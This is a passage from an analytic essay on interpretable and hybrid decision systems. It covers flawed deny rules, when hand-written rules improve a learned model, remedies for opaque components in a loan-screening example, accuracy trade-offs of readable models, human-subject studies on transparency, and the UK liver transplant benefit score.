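This kind of mistake was common. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati checked deny rules against every possible request under five public policies. Of the 23 rules that one of the two researchers had written from explicit restrictions, 16 refused requests that the policy allows. Three language models, given only the policies' prose and a list of attributes, made the same mistake in 63 of 109 rules. In 97% of the conflicts, the deny rule conflicted with a policy rule other than the one it was based on.

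On the two largest policies, the only ones with explicit restrictions, unchecked deny lists would have blocked between 16% and 78% of all allowed requests. These figures may not carry over to other organisations, but the check takes little computing time. A 2014 laptop listed all 600,000 possible requests under one policy in less than half a second.

Sampling is a poor substitute, because if a rule wrongly refuses 400 of the 600,000 requests, a random sample of 1,000 will miss all 400 about half the time.

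A deny rule can also have no effect. Of the language models' 113 rules, 12 covered no requests. One policy restricts "registered private receivers", but all 16 private receivers in its data are unregistered. An assessor should therefore count both the cases a safeguard wrongly blocks and the total number it blocks.

### When rules improve on a learned model

In some hybrids, rules decide the cases they cover and a learned model decides the rest. It's easy to assume that the rules make such a system better, especially if they cover many cases. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati give an exact formula for their effect:

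hybrid's error rate − learned model's error rate = covered share × (rules' error rate − learned model's error rate)

Both error rates on the right are for the covered cases only. The other cases are left out because the learned model decides them either way.

Suppose rules cover 40% of cases and get 3% of them wrong, while the learned model would get 5% of those same cases wrong. Using the rules changes the overall error rate by 0.4 × (0.03 − 0.05) = −0.008, or eight fewer errors per 1,000 cases. If the rules got 6% wrong, they would add four errors per 1,000. Wider coverage makes the effect larger, but the rules reduce errors only if their error rate is lower than the model's on the cases they cover.

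Each kind of error needs its own calculation. The table gives the difference in error rates on covered requests for one policy, where a negative number means the rules had the lower error rate. Software extracted these rules from sample requests that the researchers had labelled according to the policy, with about 15% of the labels deliberately wrong. The formula works the same way for hand-written rules.

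| Rules | Wrongful refusals | Wrongful grants |
|---|---|---|
| Only refuse | +0.942 | −0.303 |
| Only grant | −0.048 | +0.285 |
| A balanced mix | −0.033 | −0.115 |

Rules that only refuse can never grant a request wrongly, so they would look excellent if we reported only wrongful grants. Only the balanced mix reduced both kinds of error. It covered about 74% of the legitimate requests and 12% of the others, so it reduced wrongful refusals by about 2.5 percentage points and wrongful grants by about 1.4.

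Even this result held for only one of four versions of the learned model, and only when the training data had a moderate number of errors. On a second policy, every set of rules reduced one kind of error but increased the other. A lender comparing a hybrid with a learned model should likewise report wrongly declined borrowers separately from wrongly approved defaulters.

### Four remedies for a weak component

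Once the verdict has identified the weak component, its owner can confine it, replace it, freeze it or send its cases to a person.

| Remedy | Example for the loan screen | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Confine | Lower the weight of e from 20 to 5 | Loses useful information if e is a good predictor |
| Replace | Calculate e from contract type and months in the job | May lose accuracy, and someone has to collect the facts |
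| Freeze and version | Keep one version of the language model and log every change | Misses improvements and makes nothing easier to read |
| Send to a person | Refer everyone whose outcome e could change | Takes staff time, and reviewers make mistakes |

**Confining** works because e can change fewer outcomes when its weight is smaller. With a weight of 5, e could change the outcome only if F were from 40 to below 45 or from 55 to below 60, a total of 10 points of the scale instead of 35. The highest possible score would fall to 85, so the lender would also have to reconsider both lines.

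**Replacing** can still leave the language model a smaller role. The lender could use it only to extract the contract type and the months in the job, as suggested earlier, and calculate e from them separately. The model would still be an opaque component marked "not met" for its formula, so the lowest mark in that column wouldn't change. But anyone could check the two extracted facts against the letter. A verdict should mention this kind of check, because the marks wouldn't show the improvement.

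Freezing the model matters because a verdict applies to one trained model. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that training can produce many models that perform equally well but work differently inside. Two models with nearly the same accuracy may even give contradictory explanations, with a feature counting for an outcome in one and against it in the other. During training, the paper's approach fixes the set of concepts and the method for calculating their contributions, so that these stay the same from one run to the next. An assessor would still have to test whether each concept had kept its meaning.

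Freezing the model does not reduce its accuracy on the first day. Its accuracy may fall later, for example if more applicants start using chatbots to write their letters.

**Sending cases to a person** would mean 520 reviews per 1,000 applicants if the lender referred everyone whose outcome could change with e. A narrower rule is to refer only those whose outcome would change if e moved by 0.05, meaning S is within about a point of a threshold. The reviewer then becomes the weakest component in these cases because a person's judgment, like e, has no known formula, so the lender should record the reviewer's reasons.

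### What a readable replacement costs in accuracy

The loss in performance from replacing an opaque model varies a great deal, and headline figures can be misleading. *Concept bottleneck models for interpretable variable star classification with Gaia DR3* (2026) compares several models that sort 18,000 stars of varying brightness into six types, using 12 named measurements such as the period of the variation.

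| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | 99.81% |
| Ordinary neural network | 95.84% |
| Hard concept bottleneck | 94.41% |
| Logistic regression | 91.7% |

Most of the 5.4-point gap between the boosted trees and the hard concept bottleneck probably has little to do with the bottleneck, although the paper attributes the gap to guaranteeing that the model uses only named quantities. The trees were limited to the same 12 inputs, and the ordinary neural network, which has no bottleneck, was still four points behind them.

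The paper also calls the hard bottleneck fully interpretable, but its last stage is a neural network with about 3,100 parameters. It only partly meets the known-formula criterion used here because the formula is too large to reason with. Logistic regression, with 72 weights and a constant for each type, is much easier to follow. Choosing a readable formula therefore means losing closer to eight points in this comparison.

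The test may exaggerate the bottleneck's performance gap for two reasons. First, it used equal numbers of each type of star, but two types that the bottleneck handles well make up about 93% of the stars of these types in the full catalogue. With the catalogue's proportions, the gap shrinks to 1.6 F1 points. Second, the "correct" labels for three of the six types came from the catalogue's own classifier, which is also a collection of decision trees, and this may have favoured the tree-based models.

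A further version learned the 12 concepts from raw brightness measurements and reached 92.9% accuracy on a smaller set of stars. When the researchers added noise to the concept values, accuracy fell to 52.7%. Replacing the noisy values with the true ones raised it only to 68.5%, so the learned concepts can't have quite matched their names. This recovered about 39% of the lost accuracy. The paper reports 73.7%, which is actually the ratio of 68.5 to the original 92.9.

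For ordinary tables of data, the loss in predictive performance can be much smaller. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) compared models by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 for guessing).

| Model | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Four opaque models | 0.917 |
| Additive model with one curve per input | 0.900 |
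| Linear model | 0.883 |

They attribute the remaining gap of 0.017 to interactions, where the effect of one input depends on another. The figure for opaque models is an average over four kinds of model, so the best opaque model for each dataset would probably have led by more.

Selbæk and Hammer also prove that if the inputs are independent, the best one-curve-per-input explanation of an opaque model leaves out exactly the interactions that an additive model would leave out. The opaque model can still use those interactions to predict, but people reading the curves never see them. A lender that considers such curves a sufficient explanation should at least test an additive model as the decision system.

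A readable model's accuracy may also depend on irrelevant concepts, so the accuracy that matters for a verdict is what remains after they are removed. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) tests this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. A linear concept bottleneck model's accuracy fell from 0.964 to 0.851 when the researchers removed 13 concepts that were clearly irrelevant to the objects. The paper's own model fell only from 0.962 to 0.951, though it had just five irrelevant concepts to remove.

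### Do readable models usually suffice?

Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain opaque ones. In her view, this often sacrifices little accuracy. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) also argues that very small models do about as well as complicated opaque ones on most problems with tabular data and noisy outcomes.

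The argument relies on the Rashomon effect, the statistician Leo Breiman's name for the fact that many datasets allow many models with nearly the same accuracy. With so many good models, at least one may well be simple. For some types of model, such as decision trees, researchers can now list or represent all the good ones and look for one that people can read.

Critics reply that the successes come from simple tasks with few inputs. Having many good models doesn't guarantee that any is simple, and tasks such as recognising speech or objects in photographs may have no short solution. Many of these critics would still choose a readable model for a simple task.

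The recent evidence fits both positions fairly well. The 0.017 gap on tabular data supports Rudin's. For images, Engineers Ireland's *artificial intelligence researchers focus on improving models ability to explain predictions* describes a concept bottleneck that beat earlier ones at identifying bird species and skin lesions, but De Santis, one of its developers, says opaque models still outperform it. AnalyticScore's gap on written answers also supports the position opposing Rudin's.

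Rudin's view is about noisy outcomes, so the star comparison doesn't contradict it, even though logistic regression lost eight points on a table of only 12 measurements. The star labels contain very little noise, or no model could have matched them 99.8% of the time. Loan repayment is much noisier, because people lose jobs and fall ill in ways that no application form could predict.

A readable model should therefore do well on a lender's records, and a lender that prefers an opaque model should have to show that it performs better. The lender can fit both models to the same past loans and compare them on later ones, using the real mix of applicants and counting both kinds of error. Language models are good at reading free text, so the case for using one is stronger for the letters. But the screen needs only two facts from each letter, and a formula can handle the rest of the screening.

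## Whether meeting the four properties helps people

A lender that replaces a language model with a two-term formula may lose some accuracy, so the change is worthwhile only if someone can do something useful with the formula. No experiment appears to have tested the four properties together, but several have varied whether people see a model's formula and how long the formula is, which are the easiest parts to change.

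### Pricing apartments with and without the formula

The most relevant experiments are in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018). In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments, in most cases with help from a linear model. In the first experiment, some participants had a model with two inputs, number of bathrooms and floor area, and others had one with eight. Some saw the model's weights and others saw only its predictions. The two models gave the same rounded prediction for nearly every apartment, so differences in behaviour had to come from how the model looked to participants.

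For each test apartment, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw the actual prediction and then gave their own estimate of the price.

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Can people predict the model's output? | Best with two visible weights, worst with eight visible weights |
| Do they follow it on typical apartments? | No significant difference between two visible weights and eight hidden ones |
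| Do they correct a bad prediction? | People who saw the weights corrected it less |

The second result is disappointing because participants would have done better, on average, by copying the model. The third comes from an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Both models added $350,000 per bathroom, so the two extra bathrooms raised the prediction by $700,000. People who could see that weight stayed closer to the inflated prediction than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with prices divided by ten to match the rest of the country, gave the same three results.

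The third experiment asked people to price every apartment before they had seen any model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues could then measure how far each person moved towards the model's prediction:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who first estimates $800,000, sees a prediction of $1,200,000 and settles on $900,000 has a weight of advice of 100,000 / 400,000 = 0.25. Weight of advice did not differ significantly between the simplest visible model and the eight-input hidden one, but seeing the weights no longer made people do worse on the odd apartments.

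In the fourth experiment, some participants saw a message in red saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who saw the weights did worse again without the message, but there was no significant difference with it.

The researchers attribute the effect to a display full of numbers drawing attention away from the apartment itself. In the first two experiments, the procedure may also have contributed. Participants gave their final estimate while looking at their own guess of the model's prediction, and people who knew the weights had guessed the inflated figure more accurately. The fourth experiment dropped that guess and the effect remained, so this can't be the whole explanation.

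A loan officer could similarly overlook the mismatched units that gave a debt ratio of 0.033 in an earlier example. A warning that the ratio is unusually low would probably help the officer more than a display of the weights 50, 30 and 20. The officer could also give an opinion on the application before seeing the score.

These participants were members of the public working with one kind of model on one task. Bearth and colleagues cite a more encouraging 2024 study by Senoner and colleagues, in which transparent algorithms helped experts both follow accurate recommendations and reject inaccurate ones. Expertise may explain the difference, because experts have a better idea of what a normal case looks like.

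### How the length of a rule affects speed and accuracy

In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) tested simulatability directly on 1,000 people. They analysed the answers of the 930 who passed a simple addition check and said they had tried their best. Each person worked through three models by hand, then said what each model would return if one input changed. The data were synthetic, and the neural network had only three hidden units.

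| Model | Ran it correctly | Correct after the change | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 25% |

Some participants took more than half an hour over a neural network. With logistic regression, over a third of people got the answer wrong even though a worksheet took them through every step, which is more worrying for anyone who publishes a scoring formula. The worksheet may have caused some of these errors, because it ended with a step that a points-based score doesn't have. People had to calculate 1 / (1 + 2.7^(−total)) and answer "yes" if the result was at least 0.5. That happens exactly when the total is 0 or more, so they could have just checked whether the total was negative.

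Slack and colleagues also counted the basic operations that each model performed. In their example tree, a case that passes five branches takes 17 operations and one that passes ten takes 32. People took longer when there were more operations. The paper's abstract reports that accuracy also fell, but the drop was clear only for the trees. People consistently failed on the largest networks, which took more than 100 operations. No other type of model in the experiment was that large, so we can't tell whether the size or the type of model caused the failures.

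*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) avoided this problem by using only sets of if-then rules and varying their form. Participants used the rules to recommend food or medicine to imaginary aliens, so nobody could have prior knowledge of them. The table gives the estimated effect on the time participants took to answer correctly.

| Change to the rules | Extra time per answer |
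|---|---|
| One more line | About 1 second |
| One more term in a rule's output | 1.6 to 2.4 seconds |
| One more newly defined concept | About 6 seconds |
| Defining concepts separately by name, instead of writing them out inside the rules | 8 to 13 seconds |

Repeating the same condition in several rules had no significant effect. The two effects of length were statistically significant in only one of the two settings, and the paper's text reports one setting while its table reports the other. None of the changes significantly affected accuracy, probably because the researchers told participants to put accuracy before speed. The researchers dropped more than half of their 900 recruits, mostly for failing practice questions, so the results describe people who could already read such rules.

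The last row of the table is some evidence against named components, because the named concepts slowed people down. But these participants had never met the concepts before and had to look up each definition and work out whether it applied. A loan officer uses "debt ratio" every day and can read r = 0.4 in the record. The result therefore supports displaying each value beside its name more than it supports removing the names.

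People were also slower and generally less accurate when Lage and colleagues asked them whether changing an input would change the outcome. This is another reason for the lender to work that out for rejected applicants.

### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Newer experiments have not overturned the apartment results. Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, asked 280 people to predict hourly bike rentals. They offered an additive model and showed half the participants its curves, one for each input. Some could also adjust the model's predictions by up to 50 bikes. Of these participants, 180 had to decide at the start whether to use the model.

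| Condition | Chose to use the model |
|---|---|
| Saw the curves | 63.9% |
| Did not see them | 60.2% |
| Could adjust predictions | 73.9% |
| Could not adjust them | 51.1% |

Only the effect of adjusting was statistically significant. Across all 280 participants, the average error was 108.8 bikes with the curves and 115.9 without, a difference that could be due to chance. Bohlen and colleagues calculate that reliably detecting such a small effect would take 1,289 participants, so the curves may still help slightly. Participants saw the curves only once, before making any predictions, and nobody checked whether they had studied them.

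This suggests that officers may accept the loan screen more readily if they can correct it than if they can only read it. The evidence is indirect because participants changed the final prediction, not an intermediate value.

*Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026) reports early results from about 40 people who had help reading charts about a model, either through conversation or as questions and answers. They correctly answered 48% of questions about how the model worked and 33% of questions about where it went wrong, compared with 20% and 17% for guessing. The form of help made no significant difference to how well they found errors. Both groups had help, so the study can't show how much it added. But participants got two thirds of the questions about the model's errors wrong, which is a poor basis for relying on users to catch such errors.

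### Simple models that people misread

Decision trees did best in the experiment by Slack and colleagues, but that doesn't show that every tree is easy to understand. Data Responsibly's *Principles for Making Transparent Algorithmic Systems*, a guide for organisations, gives the same warning as Lipton about simple types of model. It mentions research in which tree diagrams were very poor at helping people identify the most important attribute in a system's decisions, but doesn't name the study.

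The likely source is *It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022). Three of its four authors also wrote a longer guide, *Algorithmic Transparency Playbook* (Bell, Stoyanovich and Nov, 2023). The 2022 study compared interpretable and black-box models for public policy and did not find that people could explain the interpretable ones better. The two reasons it suggests are that the built-in displays of simple models have weaknesses and that more information about a model may confuse people.

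Trees can do well in one study and badly in another because the tasks are different. A person can follow one case by making a few comparisons and ignoring the rest of the tree, but to find the most important attribute, they have to consider every branch and how many cases reach it. Suppose the first test in a lender's tree is whether the applicant is over 21, and all the other tests are about debt. A reader would naturally pick age as the most important attribute because it's at the top, but if nearly every applicant is over 21, age affects very few decisions.

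The finding by Bell and colleagues is about how well people perform with a model, so it doesn't show that black-box models are transparent. But it means a lender can't cite a model's type as evidence that its staff understand the model.

### Which property helps which reader

Most of these experiments put people in the role of someone who uses a model's advice. People in other roles need different things from the same system. *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes six roles, several of which one person can hold, and uses a loan application as one of its examples. It discusses whether each role needs explanations of particular outputs, transparency about how the system works, or both. The table applies the roles to the loan screen, and its last column extends the paper's analysis to the four properties.

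| Role | In the loan screen | Goal | Most useful property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creator | The developers | Improve the system | All four, with observable intermediates for finding faults |
| Operator | The officer who enters applications | Enter the right data and pass on useful results | Named components and observable intermediates |
| Executor | The managers who decide how to act on scores | Make good decisions | Explicit thresholds |
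| Decision-subject | The applicant | Challenge or change the decision | Explicit thresholds, with the applicant's own intermediate values |
| Data-subject | People whose data trained the language model | Know how their data affect others | None, because the properties don't cover training |
| Examiner | A regulator or ombudsman | Test the system and investigate past decisions | Known formulas, with observable intermediates for past cases |

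Tomsett and colleagues doubt that transparency makes much difference to executors who don't operate the system themselves. This applies only partly to the loan screen. Managers can set the approval line at 60 without understanding the language model's internal workings, but they need to know what a score of 60 means.

Applicants need information they can act on. Data Responsibly gives the example of a rejected applicant who learns that age was the most important factor, which is true but useless to someone who wants to reapply. The guide also describes a public employment service whose staff rarely used a system's outputs and explanations but wanted to keep the system as a backup. If loan officers behave like this, how often they open an explanation will be a poor measure of whether they value it.

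In the apartment experiments, too, the formula helped the people examining the model but hindered some of the people using its advice. Participants who saw the weights were worse at correcting the model's mistake. But the researchers had found that mistake by reading the weights. They noticed how much the model added for each bathroom and designed apartments that would expose the mistake, which Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues say would have been harder with a black box. A lender could reasonably give its auditors the full formula and keep it off the officer's main screen, one click away.

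### The UK liver transplant score

In March 2018, the UK began using a national formula to match livers from deceased donors to patients. As NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* explains, the organisation expected the change to increase the life-years gained from transplants and reduce deaths on the waiting list. For each liver, the scheme ranks most compatible patients by their Transplant Benefit Score (TBS):

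TBS = M2 − M1

NHS Blood and Transplant defines M2 as the patient's estimated five-year survival after a transplant from this donor, and M1 as estimated five-year survival on the waiting list. In *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, Allen, Taylor and colleagues describe how they built both estimates from national registry data. The score is therefore a small hybrid system in which a hand-written subtraction combines two learned components.

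Attia, Webb and colleagues (2024) report in *Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK* that, after the scheme began, donor livers shifted from younger to older patients, death rates became equal across age groups, and short-term deaths on the waiting list fell. The scheme thus made progress on one of its two aims, so it is hard to call the shift simply a fault. The argument against the shift is that younger patients usually have more years to gain.

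The definition suggests how this could happen. Here are two invented patients whose remaining years, for simplicity, are certain.

| | Patient aged 30 | Patient aged 62 |
|---|---|---|
| Years left without a transplant | 6 | 1 |
| Years left with a transplant | 36 | 11 |
| Years gained | 30 | 10 |
| Years gained within the first five | 0 | 4 |

A score that counts only the first five years ranks the older patient first, although the younger one would gain three times as many years. A good argument for that order is that the older patient will die within a year while the younger one can wait, so both will live if another suitable liver arrives in time. But the younger patient's score starts to rise only when death is less than five years away, and even then, patients who are closer to death and would do equally well after a transplant rank higher. The real estimates are probabilities based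 on many characteristics of the patient and donor, so the five-year limit may be only part of the cause.

An examiner could have raised the question before launch using three of the four checks. In checking names, the examiner would compare "transplant benefit" with its definition and find that it covers only five years of benefit, much as "history" in the loan screen covers only the last missed payment. In checking thresholds, the examiner would list five years as a cut-off and ask who chose it, on what grounds, and how the ranking would look at ten. With the full formulas for M1 and M2, the examiner could see how the score changes when only a patient's age changes.

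Observable intermediates would have been less useful for finding the pattern. A doctor who can see both M1 and M2 can tell whether a patient's low score comes from good prospects on the list or poor prospects after surgery. But one patient's record can't show that livers are moving between age groups. Finding that requires counting transplants by age before and after the change, which can be done without the formula.

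Publication probably helped others study the effect, since it is hard to model how a score treats different ages without knowing how it works. But publication didn't lead to quick agreement. More than five years after the scheme began, Prasad, Hakeem and colleagues (2023) wrote to The Lancet about the score in *UK liver transplantation allocation algorithm*, and Stutchfield, Attia and colleagues (2023) replied in the same issue. Several specialists who signed the reply also worked on the 2024 study of age, and one of them, Ian Rowe, also appears in NHS Blood and Transplant's paper on updating the score.

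Patients were in a much weaker position. PSC Support's *National Liver Offering Scheme Introduced*, a notice from a patient charity, told people on the waiting list to expect a letter explaining the scheme. The official public description says the scheme helps to place each liver with "the patient most likely to benefit from it". A 30-year-old reading this would have had no reason to suspect a five-year limit, and even the formula would not have shown how many people of that age were getting livers. Allen and colleagues had simulated how different scoring rules would allocate livers among past patients. The most direct safeguard would be to publish the results of such a simulation by age group before a score comes into use.
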